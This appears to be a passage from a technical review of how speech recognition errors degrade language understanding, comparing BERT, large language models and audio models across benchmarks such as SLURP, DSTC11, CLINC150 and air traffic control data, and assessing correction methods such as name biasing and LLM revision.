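BERT lost 28 points on recordings of real users, compared with 11 in the simulation. Retraining raised its score by 7.5 points in the simulation but only 3.9 on the real recordings.

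Different wording accounts for some of this. The users didn't read MultiWOZ's sentences aloud, and in the team's error analysis unfamiliar phrasing contributed to 44% of BERT's mistakes, spoken features to 29% and noise to 25%, with some mistakes counted in more than one category. In one case, BERT found nothing in "How much should I pay for the train ticket?", although the recogniser had transcribed it correctly.

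Liu and colleagues conclude that LAUG reflects real problems and helps to solve them. Both models improved, which supports this conclusion, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The percentages in the error analysis imply that it covered 48 faulty outputs before retraining and 44 after, so the apparent size of the gain may depend on a handful of utterances.

Another benchmark, RADDLE (Peng and colleagues, 2021), tests dialogue models on speech errors. According to Kubis and colleagues, it is meant to favour models that generalise well, so it also includes varied wording, unseen entities and requests outside the system's domain.

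### Does a synthetic voice predict the loss with human speakers?

Two studies covered earlier tested the same models on synthetic and human speech with the same wording. On the questions that Ravichander and colleagues collected, synthetic speech caused only 43% of the drop in BERT's performance that human speech caused. On the DSTC11 dialogues, synthetic speech caused about 83% of the drop that human speech caused. The DSTC11 organisers filtered their recordings, which may have narrowed the difference.

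Kubis and colleagues are more optimistic about synthetic speech. They repeated their analysis on SLURP's human recordings and concluded that using synthetic speech made no significant difference to the outcome. However, the recogniser's WER was about 16% on the human recordings and 11–12% on the two synthetic voices.

Their robustness scores can explain both results, because the scores cover only utterances whose transcript differs from the original text. One score is the share of these utterances for which the model's output stayed the same, which was 80% to 84% for intents and 34% to 37% for slots. Suppose recognition errors appear in the transcripts of 50% of human utterances but only 30% of synthetic ones, and one in five of those transcripts changes the predicted intent. The robustness score is then 80% for both kinds of speech, but the predicted intent changes for 10% of all human utterances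 and 6% of all synthetic ones. Synthetic speech may therefore be a fair guide to how a recognition error affects an understanding model, but not to how often errors happen.

*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem. The study made synthetic copies of 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences, with each type of copy closer to the original than the last. Some used a stock voice, some cloned the speaker's voice, and some added the background noise and sound quality of the real recording. Six recognisers transcribed every version.

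The team defined the worth of the synthetic set as the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would give an equally accurate estimate of a recogniser's WER. They also calculated the rank correlation between errors on the synthetic sentences and on their real counterparts, which shows whether the same sentences are difficult in both.

| Test speech | Agreement on difficult sentences | Average error in WER (points) | Worth in real recordings |
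|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.38 | 5.8 | 9 |
| XTTS, stock voice with real sound quality | 0.35 | 1.9 | 45 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.41 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Chatterbox, cloned voice | 0.55 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, cloned voice with real sound quality | 0.50 | 1.4 | 122 |
| VoxCPM2, cloned voice | 0.62 | 10.2 | 3 |
| The same real recordings | 1.00 | 0.0 | 251 |

The 507 sentences spoken by the stock voice of the speech synthesiser XTTS are as informative about the true error rate as nine real recordings would be. The voices cloned by VoxCPM2, another synthesiser, best predicted which sentences were hard to recognise, but they were so easy to recognise overall that their word error rate was 10 points too low.

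Adding noise to synthetic speech is a common way to make it harder to recognise, and it can bring the average WER close to that of real speech. However, the noise often creates errors in the wrong sentences. With the Piper synthesiser, it reduced the agreement with real speech on which sentences were difficult from 0.48 to about 0.40. Even without added noise, about a quarter of the transcripts of the stock XTTS voice had errors in sentences that the same recogniser got right in the real recording.

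The estimates of how many real recordings the synthetic speech is worth are imprecise. The best one, 122, has a 95% range from 49 to 239, and it falls to 70 with a larger panel of 19 recognisers. The study also tested only transcription, not intents or entities. Still, a team that can record a hundred real users will probably learn more about its error rate from them than from thousands of sentences in a stock voice. Synthetic speech did better at ranking recognisers. All the Chatterbox versions of these sentences gave the same ranking of the six recognisers as the real recordings.

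The four substitutes for live users compare as follows.

| Test material | Errors it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and scanning errors | Strings the model has never seen | Wrong but real words; merged and dropped words |
| Homophone swaps | Real words that sound the same | Similar sounds; merged and dropped words |
| Synthetic speech and a recogniser | All the kinds above except typing errors, in plausible places | Accents, hesitations and the true number of errors |
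| Human recordings and a recogniser | The errors those speakers cause | People and places absent from the recordings |

### Which TextFlint results carry over to speech?

TextFlint's unseen-entity result is the most applicable to speech, but only as a warning that taggers struggle with unfamiliar names. Taggers lost 27 points when unfamiliar names replaced familiar ones, and the DSTC11 organisers found a similar weakness in a dialogue tracker even without speech input. A recogniser that writes a name as "lester" also gives the model an unfamiliar name. The 27-point loss doesn't carry over to speech, however, because TextFlint replaces nearly every name, while a recogniser leaves many intact.

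TextFlint's general transformations that lowercase text and remove punctuation should also be informative, because some recognisers produce text in exactly this form. A developer can apply them together to find out how much of a model's performance loss comes from formatting.

The typo result is a poor basis for predicting the loss on speech. A recogniser wouldn't make most of these errors, and a system still gets full credit for marking the misspelled "Shenghai" as a place. The longer-names test is even less relevant, since recognition errors don't usually turn a short name into a long one. The small loss from joining sentences is also weak evidence that the loss on transcripts would be small. Transcripts often lack sentence breaks, but they may also lack punctuation and capitals, which this test does not remove.

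The cross-category score of 44 does not carry over to speech at all, because TextFlint's edited sentences have no speaker whose meaning the original label could preserve. Keeping the original label would make sense for speech errors. In the earnings calls that Szymański and colleagues studied, the recogniser turned the company "jj bistricer" into "jj best research", which the tagger marked as a person. The speaker meant a company, so the tagger should be scored against that label.

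## Are large language models still sensitive to recognition errors?

Large language models are still sensitive to recognition errors, but how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on the task. In tests from 2026, recognition errors barely changed predictions of who would speak next in a meeting, lowered a voice agent's accuracy by 7 to 10 points, and left an air traffic control system with no fully correct output. Most of the models tested are small or more than a year old. None of the studies below covers a model released in late 2026, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

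### ChatGPT in 2023

In an early test, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the transcripts from ASR-GLUE and Spoken SQuAD with a description of each task but no worked examples. For ASR-GLUE, they used two of the six speakers, chosen at random, and five of the six tasks. The table compares the results with those of BERT, which Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned for each task and tested on all six speakers.

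| Task | BERT, clean text | BERT, high noise | ChatGPT, clean text | ChatGPT, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 71.0 |
| QQP | 87.2 | 67.8 | 80.2 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 77.2 | 88.1 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 52.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 |
| SciTail | 94.7 | 62.4 | 71.7 | 66.1 |

ChatGPT lost fewer points than BERT on three tasks but more on SST-2 and QNLI, even though the two speakers it was tested on had a lower WER than the average of all six. The largest difference was on SciTail, where ChatGPT lost 6 points and BERT lost 32. But ChatGPT started 23 points lower, so it finished less than 4 points ahead.

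On 947 questions from Spoken SQuAD, recognition errors lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 94.7% to 82.4%. This may understate the harm, because the articles come from Wikipedia and ChatGPT could have answered some questions from memory. For example, when asked which Roman numeral would have named the 50th Super Bowl, ChatGPT correctly answered L even though the recogniser had turned "Super Bowl L" into "super bowl al".

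Li and colleagues also examined a few hundred items by hand. Errors in names did not affect ChatGPT's answer in 76% of cases on ASR-GLUE and 53% on Spoken SQuAD, where the answer is often a name.

### Intent detection under noise

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 120 requests from CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents. They generated synthetic speech from the requests, added white noise, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. Claude received a list of the intents but no examples. They compared Claude with a simple classifier that had learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs go with each intent.

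| Speech | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 98.3 | 92.5 |
| 20 dB | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| 10 dB | 97.5 | 90.8 |
| 5 dB | 95.8 | 88.3 |
| 0 dB | 92.5 | 80.0 |

At 0 dB, where the noise is as powerful as the speech, the WER was 28.9%. Claude's errors rose from 2 to 9 out of 120, and the classifier's rose from 9 to 24.

The study also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder, which scored about the same as Claude on clean CLINC150 text (89.1% against 88.5%). It did not test RoBERTa under noise, so the result doesn't show that language models are more robust to noise than encoders. The abstract gives the figures of 92.5 and 80.0 right after a comparison with RoBERTa, so a reader could easily mistake 80.0 for RoBERTa's score.

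RoBERTa may be less sensitive to recognition errors than a word-count classifier. *SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) compared the two on synthetic radio messages from ships, which the models had to sort into four levels of urgency. On clean text, both had an average F1 of 0.67 across the four levels. On the noisiest transcripts, with a WER of 36.2%, RoBERTa scored 0.60 and the word-count classifier 0.42.

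The 120 requests also seem to have suited Claude unusually well. On all the CLINC150 test requests that match one of the 150 intents, Claude scored 89.2% and the word-count classifier scored 90.7%. In that larger test, Claude could also answer that a request matched none of the intents, which may explain part of the difference. Still, its 6-point lead on clean speech is unlikely to be typical.

### Encoders against language models in Bangla

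*Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders and language models on the same transcripts. The task was event detection, which means marking the word that signals an event, such as "earthquake", and choosing its type from a list of 40. The clean test sentences came from Bangla newspapers and the ASR transcripts from television news on YouTube.

The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled newspaper sentences, then trained another version of each on both newspaper sentences and ASR transcripts. The language models also received written definitions of the events. The table gives F1 averaged over the event types.

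| Model | Newspapers | ASR transcripts | ASR transcripts, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Base (encoder) | 67.4 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | 68.9 | 58.3 | 69.4 |
| XLM-R Base (encoder) | 67.4 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 70.6 | 56.9 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.3 | 48.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.6 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
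| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 66.4 |

When trained only on newspapers, the encoders scored 11 to 14 points lower on the transcripts than on newspapers, while the language models scored 1 to 7 points lower. Sijan and colleagues conclude that language models are markedly more robust. But only Gemma 3 4B scored higher than the encoders on the transcripts, and it beat BanglaBERT Large by just over a point.

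The gap is also hard to interpret because the two test sets contain different sentences. Broadcast speech differs from newspaper writing, and the study has no clean transcripts of the broadcasts to separate the effect of this difference from that of recognition errors. Mixed training raised the encoders' scores on transcripts by 11 to 12 points and nearly closed the gap. Most of their loss therefore came from unfamiliarity with this kind of text rather than from unrecoverable words. After mixed training, the best encoder was 3 points ahead of the best language model.

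A separate test added simulated typing errors to the same newspaper sentences, so the loss is easier to interpret. Averaged over several error rates, BanglaBERT Large dropped from 68.9 to 50.3, while Llama 3.1 8B dropped only from 57.6 to 54.6. XLM-R Large dropped 9 points but still had the highest score, 61.4. With errors in 40% of the words, the larger language models did better than the encoders when the event word was misspelled. When only the surrounding words had errors, most of the differences were not significant. Typing errors are a poor substitute for recognition errors, but the result suggests that language models have an advantage when the key word is damaged.

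### One wrong word in a request to an agent

Many voice systems now use a language model as an agent that turns a request into a tool call, a structured instruction to another program. For "set the temperature to 22", the call might be set_temp(22). Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, tested such agents on 594 requests in synthetic speech, transcribed by three recognisers. An output counted as correct only if the model chose the right tool and values for what the speaker had said, or correctly made no call.

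| Input to Qwen2.5-7B | WER | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | 0% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

The model lost more than one point of accuracy for each point of WER. To find out which words mattered, Wang and colleagues took 210 of the requests and made several versions of each, editing a single word of a different kind in each version. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The last column of the table shows how often real ASR transcripts with an error in that kind of word led to a wrong output.

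| Word affected | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B (points) | Loss, Llama-3.1-8B (points) | Wrong outputs after real ASR errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "don't" | 25.7 | 23.3 | 48% |
| Number | 21.9 | 19.0 | 34% |
| Name | 17.1 | 15.7 | 29% |
| Word that signals the intent | 12.4 | 10.5 | 26% |
| Other slot value | 9.5 | 8.6 | 18% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 3.3 | 9% |
| Other word | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7% |

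Both models are most sensitive to errors in the same words, and the effects of real recognition errors follow the same order. The real errors are less clear evidence because one transcript can contain several, and the table counts that transcript under each error.

Number edits spoiled surprisingly few calls, only 51 of the 210. If Qwen2.5-7B got 82% of these requests right before the edit, as it did in the full set, about 70% of those correct calls stayed correct. A model that sees only the text cannot detect that a recogniser has turned "22" into "32", so nearly every edit of that kind should spoil the call. Presumably many of the edits were milder, such as a misspelled number that the model could still interpret, so the figure of 21.9 points understates the harm of replacing one valid number with another.

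### Air traffic control

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 real radio messages between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport. For each message, a language model had to identify the action, such as taxiing or holding, and extract details such as the callsign and runway.

Their main measure, the Risk Score, gives more weight to dangerous mistakes. Each type of action has a set of critical slots. The score for one message is

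score = r × (total weight of the correct critical slots) / (total weight of all the critical slots)

The weights come from a survey of five licensed controllers, who rated how much an error in each kind of detail would affect safety. A callsign has a weight of 1.00, a radio frequency 0.30 and the name of a controller's position 0.25. The factor r is 1 if the model identifies the action correctly. Otherwise it is 0 for a high-risk action such as taxiing, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. The Risk Score is the average over all messages, and a higher score is better, despite the name.

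Suppose a controller says "Singapore three two one, contact tower on one one eight decimal two five". Contacting another controller is a medium-risk action, and its critical slots are the callsign, the frequency and the controller.

| Model's output | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 × 1.55 / 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Wrong frequency | 1 × 1.25 / 1.55 | 0.81 |
| Wrong callsign | 1 × 0.55 / 1.55 | 0.35 |
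| Wrong action, correct slots | 0.4 × 1.55 / 1.55 | 0.40 |

A wrong frequency does little harm because the pilot will probably notice the silence and ask again, but a wrong callsign can send an instruction to another aircraft.

Chang and colleagues transcribed the recordings with five recognisers and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the share of messages in which the action and all the critical slots were correct.

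| Input to GPT-4o-mini | Action F1 | Entity F1 | Risk Score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Whisper-large | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Whisper-medium | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Whisper-small | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Whisper-turbo | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On transcripts from the Whisper models, GPT-4o-mini identified actions about as well as before, but its entity F1 fell by two thirds or more. Chang and colleagues conclude that even small recognition errors can invalidate a safety-critical instruction. A single wrong digit can do this, but they report no WER, so the errors in this test may not have been small. They also don't describe adapting the recognisers to radio speech or giving them the callsigns in use at the airport, both of which would probably be done in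 a working system.

The scoring may have added to the loss. A slot counts as correct only if more than 90% of its words overlap with the reference, so all four words of a four-word callsign must match. If the reference has "three two one" and Whisper writes "321", the scorer would count a correctly recognised number as wrong. The paper doesn't mention converting numbers to a common format.

The zeros in the last column suggest a problem of this kind. The callsign is a critical slot for every action in the scheme, and the only one for some actions, such as telling a pilot to stand by. Callsigns would have to fail nearly every time for none of the five recognisers to produce a measurable share of fully correct messages. Radio noise and unfamiliar airline names might cause this, but so would a difference in how the two texts write numbers. Rescoring the same outputs with the numbers in one format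 would show how much of the loss is real.

GPT-4o-mini is also weak at this task, getting only 16% of messages fully correct on clean transcripts. GPT-5.1 reached 42%, Gemini 3 Pro 26% and Gemini 3 Flash 25%. Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Qwen-Plus, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek's chat model and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 9% and 24%. Chang and colleagues did not test these ten other models on ASR transcripts. A stronger model might make better use of a transcript with errors, but it could not recover a lost callsign without another source, such as a list of the aircraft on the ground.

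### A looser rule for distress calls

Atia and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract details from radio messages and came to a more favourable conclusion. On their noisiest transcripts, the model did better than hand-written search patterns on every field, including the ship's name, position and identification number. They did not run it on clean text, so the study does not measure its robustness gap.

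Their scoring is much more lenient than the air traffic study's. For most fields, it accepts any value at least 70% similar to the correct one. A ship's identification number has nine digits. If two are wrong, seven still match, and the usual formula (twice the number of matching characters, divided by the combined length of the two strings) gives 14/18, or 78%, so the number is accepted even though it belongs to another ship or to none.

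The researchers also checked which details survive in the noisiest transcripts. Claude Sonnet extracted the fields, and for 48 messages a human reviewer judged whether each field was consistent with the original.

| Field | Consistent with the original |
|---|---|
| Position | 92% |
| Nature of the incident | 92% |
| People on board | 73% |
| Ship's name | 48% |
| Identification number | 19% |
| Call sign | 17% |

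Recognition errors affected positions far less than call signs, although positions also consist mostly of numbers. In "35 degrees 42.5 minutes north", the words around the numbers show what each number measures and limit its possible values. A call sign such as ABC1234 is an arbitrary string, so the recogniser and the language model have nothing to check it against.

### Tasks that lose little

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, used language models to estimate anxiety and depression in 111 people from one or two minutes of speech about life during a Covid lockdown. The speakers had also filled in a standard questionnaire. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' estimates and the questionnaire scores, using human transcripts and transcripts from the smallest of three Whisper models, which had a WER of 10.1%.

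| Model | Anxiety, human transcript | Anxiety, ASR transcript | Depression, human transcript | Depression, ASR transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Phi-4's estimates of anxiety were slightly better on the ASR transcripts. Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to Whisper leaving out hesitations such as "erm", which Phi-4 had treated as signs of anxiety. They describe the models' validity as largely preserved. This is fair for Phi-4, but it overstates the result for Gemma-2-9B, whose correlation for depression fell by a fifth.

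Llama-3.1-8B also became less consistent on ASR transcripts. The researchers ran each model three times on every transcript and measured the agreement between runs, where 1 means perfect agreement. For anxiety, Llama's agreement fell from 0.75 on human transcripts to 0.36 on ASR transcripts, while the other two models stayed at about 0.9 or above. The correlations don't show this inconsistency because they use the average of the three runs, but a clinic that ran Llama only once would get a less reliable estimate.

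Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, found almost no loss in performance on meeting recordings, even though the error rate was much higher, with Whisper large-v3 at a WER of 24.1%. The models had to work out whom a speaker was addressing, whether someone else would speak next, and who it would be.

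| Model and transcript | Addressee (accuracy) | Change of speaker (accuracy) | Next speaker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, human transcript | 52.3 | 66.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, ASR transcript | 51.2 | 65.6 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, human transcript | 61.4 | 69.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ASR transcript | 59.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |

Many of the errors were missing filler words, which hardly affect the meaning. The models also received the correct name of every speaker, and Gemini had the audio and video as well. On two of the tasks, Qwen3-14B had little accuracy to lose. A program that always answers "the whole group" gets 47.6% of addressees right, and one that always predicts a change of speaker is right 63.7% of the time. It is also unclear from the paper whether the earlier part of each conversation came from the recogniser or from the human transcript. This matters because removing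 that earlier part cut Qwen's score for predicting the next speaker from 51.1 to 36.9.

WER doesn't explain which tasks lose most. Wang and colleagues' agent lost 7 points at a WER of 6%, while the meeting models lost at most 1.5 points at 24%. Whether the answer has to reproduce particular words matters more. A tool call or a callsign usually depends on a few words that the speaker says once, whereas an estimate of someone's mood draws on around 150 words, no single one of which is essential. Programming questions also depend on particular words. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that recognisers drop underscores and replace code terms with similar-sounding ordinary words, and that GPT-4o-mini is not inherently robust to such errors.

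### Restoring a word or inventing one

Language models have learned which words tend to occur together, so they can sometimes infer the correct word when the recognizer gets one wrong. The same ability can lead them to accept a wrong word that fits the sentence, or replace one wrong word with another.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an article named the magazine editor Thomas Commerford Martin, and the recogniser wrote "thomas comer for the margin". ChatGPT pointed out the error and gave the correct name, but it only had to match the misrecognised name to the intact one in the question, "Who was Thomas Commerford Martin?" It failed on a similar case, where "Tesla's father" had become "kesslers father". When asked what Tesla's father had promised his son, it replied that the text seemed to be about someone named Kessler and asked for the right one. The researchers counted this as a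 failure, although a booking service should often ask again when a name makes no sense.

Recognition errors do the least harm when the rest of the text still determines the meaning. Hu, Segura and colleagues (*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, 2026) changed written questions to imitate speech and dictation, without using a recogniser, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. Replacing words with homophones lowered accuracy by only 0.4%, relative to the score on the original questions. This was a mild test, with at most three replacements per question and none in number words. Rewriting the question more concisely, as some dictation tools do, lowered accuracy by 24%, partly because the rewriting sometimes changed what the question asked.

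Hu and colleagues also scored unchanged questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These switches mostly cancel out in an average score, but a study that counts how many answers change after recognition errors will overstate the harm unless it also measures how many change without them.

The more dangerous failures look like normal output. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* gives examples from a pipeline of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-3B, run on audio with other voices in the background. The request "turn off the screen brightness" became "turn off this room privately", and the pipeline switched off a privacy mode. When Whisper transcribed the earlier question about rain on Monday as "Is it going straight on Monday?", the pipeline treated it as a question about transport. Nothing in either output would cause a smart-home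 program to reject it. But when "heat down" became "feet down", the pipeline returned a command to deactivate "feet", which a check against the list of devices would catch.

Jung and Choi found that an error in a single Korean character can change a question's meaning. If the altered question also makes sense, nothing in the text shows the language model that there is an error. The same problem arises when developers use language models to correct transcripts before the understanding stage. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) found that these correctors also damage transcripts that were already right.

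### Models that take audio directly

A model that receives the audio doesn't depend on a recogniser's choice of words. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* compared Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio, with a pipeline of Whisper large-v3 and a Qwen2.5 text model of the same size. The researchers fine-tuned both on written commands only. The table gives intent accuracy and entity F1 on SLURP for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

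| Input | Intents, audio model | Intents, pipeline | Entities, audio model | Entities, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | 91.6 | 91.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Speech, no added noise | 86.0 | 82.0 | 65.1 | 59.8 |
| Speech with other voices, 10 dB | 74.9 | 68.0 | 54.5 | 51.1 |
| Speech with other voices, 0 dB | 33.3 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 20.7 |

The audio model scored 4 to 9 points higher on intents at every noise level. Its lead on entities was smaller, and the 3-billion-parameter versions of the two systems scored almost the same on entities once there was noise. Both systems still got at least two thirds of the intents wrong when the background voices were as loud as the speaker.

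The pipeline's scores without added noise also help measure progress since 2020, when Bastianelli and colleagues tested HerMiT, a recurrent network, on SLURP. With clean transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B was well ahead of HerMiT. On speech, it still led on intents, with 82.0% against 78.3% for HerMiT and its best recogniser, but its entity F1 was lower, at 59.8 against 64.2. HerMiT's recogniser was adapted to SLURP's recordings and way of writing words, whereas Whisper uses its own conventions for capitals and numbers. This difference in formatting may explain part of the pipeline's loss on entities and part of the audio model's lead.

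Other comparisons also favour audio input. Jung and Choi found that an audio model answered noisy Korean questions better than a pipeline with a roughly matched language model. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested complete voice agents in 90 scenarios with accented speech, background noise, or both. With both together, the pipelines' task completion rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points, while the average for models that take in and produce speech stayed within 5 points of its original level. Accents alone lowered the pipelines' rate by 10 points on average and by 17 for the worst one. But the two most robust pipelines kept most of their accuracy, and the main effect was that their conversations went less smoothly.

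Audio models make errors too. In the earlier SLURP example, a request for rap music became a request for rock, although Whisper had transcribed it correctly. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, asked Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni to explain their reasoning on tasks such as identifying an animal or a speaker's emotion from a recording. Both models' accuracy held steady in white noise down to 0 dB, then fell sharply. The contrast with SLURP suggests that competing voices are harder to handle than white noise, or that recognising an animal requires less detail than understanding a command.

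When the researchers replaced the recording with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni often reported no audible sound, but Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds anyway. On one set of questions, a judge model scored the similarity between Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning about silence and its reasoning about the real recording at 3.65 out of 5. Speech in the recording also easily misled both models. When a synthetic voice repeated a wrong answer over the animal sounds, no louder than the original audio, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%.

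## What reduces the damage, and by how much?

The largest gains come from giving the system something it lacked, such as a list of likely names or training examples that contain recognition errors. In recorded lectures, a language model given similar-sounding names from the slides cut the WER on names from 32% to 23%. On spoken commands to a home assistant, training on ASR transcripts raised intent accuracy from 51% to 71% at the highest error rate tested. Refinements such as contrastive training and lists of alternative words usually added less than four points.

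### Giving the recogniser a list of names

A booking service knows which cities it covers, and a phone holds its owner's contacts. Name biasing uses such a list to make the recogniser more likely to write the names on it. One way to do this is shallow fusion, which Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, a survey. While the recogniser searches for the best transcript, it adds a score from a separate language model. Leaving out a correction for length, the total is

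score(y) = Σᵢ [log p_ASR(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, X) + λ log p_LM(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

The first term is the recogniser's probability for the next piece of text, given the audio X and the text so far. The second comes from the language model, which does not use the audio but gives the listed names a high probability. The weight λ sets the language model's influence.

Suppose a customer says "Leicester", and the recogniser gives "lester" a probability of 0.5 and "leicester" 0.3, while a language model built from the list of cities gives them 0.0005 and 0.02. "Leicester" wins once the language model's weight, λ, exceeds ln(0.5/0.3) / ln(0.02/0.0005), or about 0.14. Below that, the error remains. Another customer says "Chester", which is not on the list and also gets 0.0005 from the language model. If the recogniser gives "chester" 0.8 and "leicester" 0.05, the system will output "leicester" for any λ above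 about 0.75, inserting a name the customer didn't say.

Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, note that biasing systems are sensitive to the biasing weight and often work less well as the biasing list grows. Biasing also slows recognition and requires access to the recogniser's search, which a cloud service may not allow.

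In the tests on European Parliament speeches described earlier, adding a language model to the large recogniser raised entity F1 by 12 points. The language model had no list of names, so the result doesn't measure the effect of name biasing.

### Looking up names that sound similar

Developers who cannot change the recogniser can correct its output. Pusateri and colleagues built a system for music requests that picks out the words in the transcript that might be a name, then searches a database of 2.6 million artists and titles for the entry that sounds most similar. A language model with 7 billion parameters then rewrites the transcript, using that entry as a hint.

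The search uses a network that turns each name into 40 numbers, with similar numbers for names that sound alike. For the least popular names, this search ranked the right entry first 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a search by meaning and 60% for a keyword search. The table gives the word error rate (WER) after each kind of correction.

| Correction | Popular names | Middle group | Least popular names | General requests |
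|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.98 | 7.68 | 7.98 | 4.53 |
| Language model without hints | 6.90 | 7.58 | 7.84 | 4.27 |
| Language model with hints | 4.70 | 4.97 | 4.87 | 4.18 |

Nearly all of the improvement on music requests came from the hints. Offering five candidates per name instead of one did not help further, and the team concluded that the language model could not choose between names that sound alike. The model also needed fine-tuning, because prompting it with examples made the WER much worse. Correction did no harm on the general requests, which include human recordings, but the gains on rare names were measured on synthetic voices with a single recogniser.

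Trinh and colleagues tested a similar idea on human speech, using 17 hours of lectures from an MIT course on animal behaviour. A tagger marks the names in the transcript and in the lecture slides. For each name in the transcript, a program keeps only the slide names with the same entity type and phonetic code, a short string that represents a word's sound. A language model then either keeps the transcript name or replaces it with one of these candidates, based on the sentences in which the candidates appear.

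| Revision of Whisper's transcript | WER on names | WER on other words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 7.0 |
| Similar-sounding name from the slides, no language model | 25.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the full text of the slides | 43.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini with similar-sounding names only | 22.7 | 7.0 |

The lookup alone achieved 7.0 of the 9.6 points, so it is worth trying before paying for a language model. However, it chooses at random among names with the same code, and it turned "margaret mead" into "margaret mit". Giving GPT-4o-mini the full text of the slides made its corrections harmful, probably because the long input led it to invent changes.

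These gains carry over to other recognisers. The WER on names fell by 9 to 10 points with each of three sizes of Whisper and with Nvidia's Canary. Each revision took about 1.2 seconds, which is acceptable for lecture captions but slow for a voice assistant.

The effect on names missing from the slides is less clear. Their WER after revision was 23.6%, which the researchers took as a sign that the method is unlikely to do harm. But they compared this with the 32.3% WER for all names before revision, not with the earlier WER for the same names.

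Names made up about 1% of the words in these lectures, so the improvement lowers the overall WER by only 0.1 points. Neither study ran an entity tagger or slot filler on the corrected transcripts, so the benefit to understanding is inferred from the WER.

### Corrections that damage correct words

A language model that corrects transcripts can also change words that were right. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, asked DeepSeek-V2 to correct transcripts of Mandarin recordings. With a plain request, the character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because of insertions. In similar tests, models continued the text, added comments or responded to the transcript as if it were a question. For example, when given "where is the nist hotel", a model apologized for being unable to answer.

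The team then added checks. The model first classifies whether a sentence contains an error. If it does, the model locates the wrong word, analyzes its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and selects one. A final check restores the original sentence if the model skipped a step. These checks lowered the error rate to 4.69%, slightly below the rate without correction, but used about four times as many input tokens and three times as many output tokens as the plain request.

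Even with the checks, the system introduced errors into 98 correct sentences while fully repairing 383 wrong ones, or about one sentence spoiled for every four repaired. Whether this helps overall depends on which words change, and the character error rate does not measure that.

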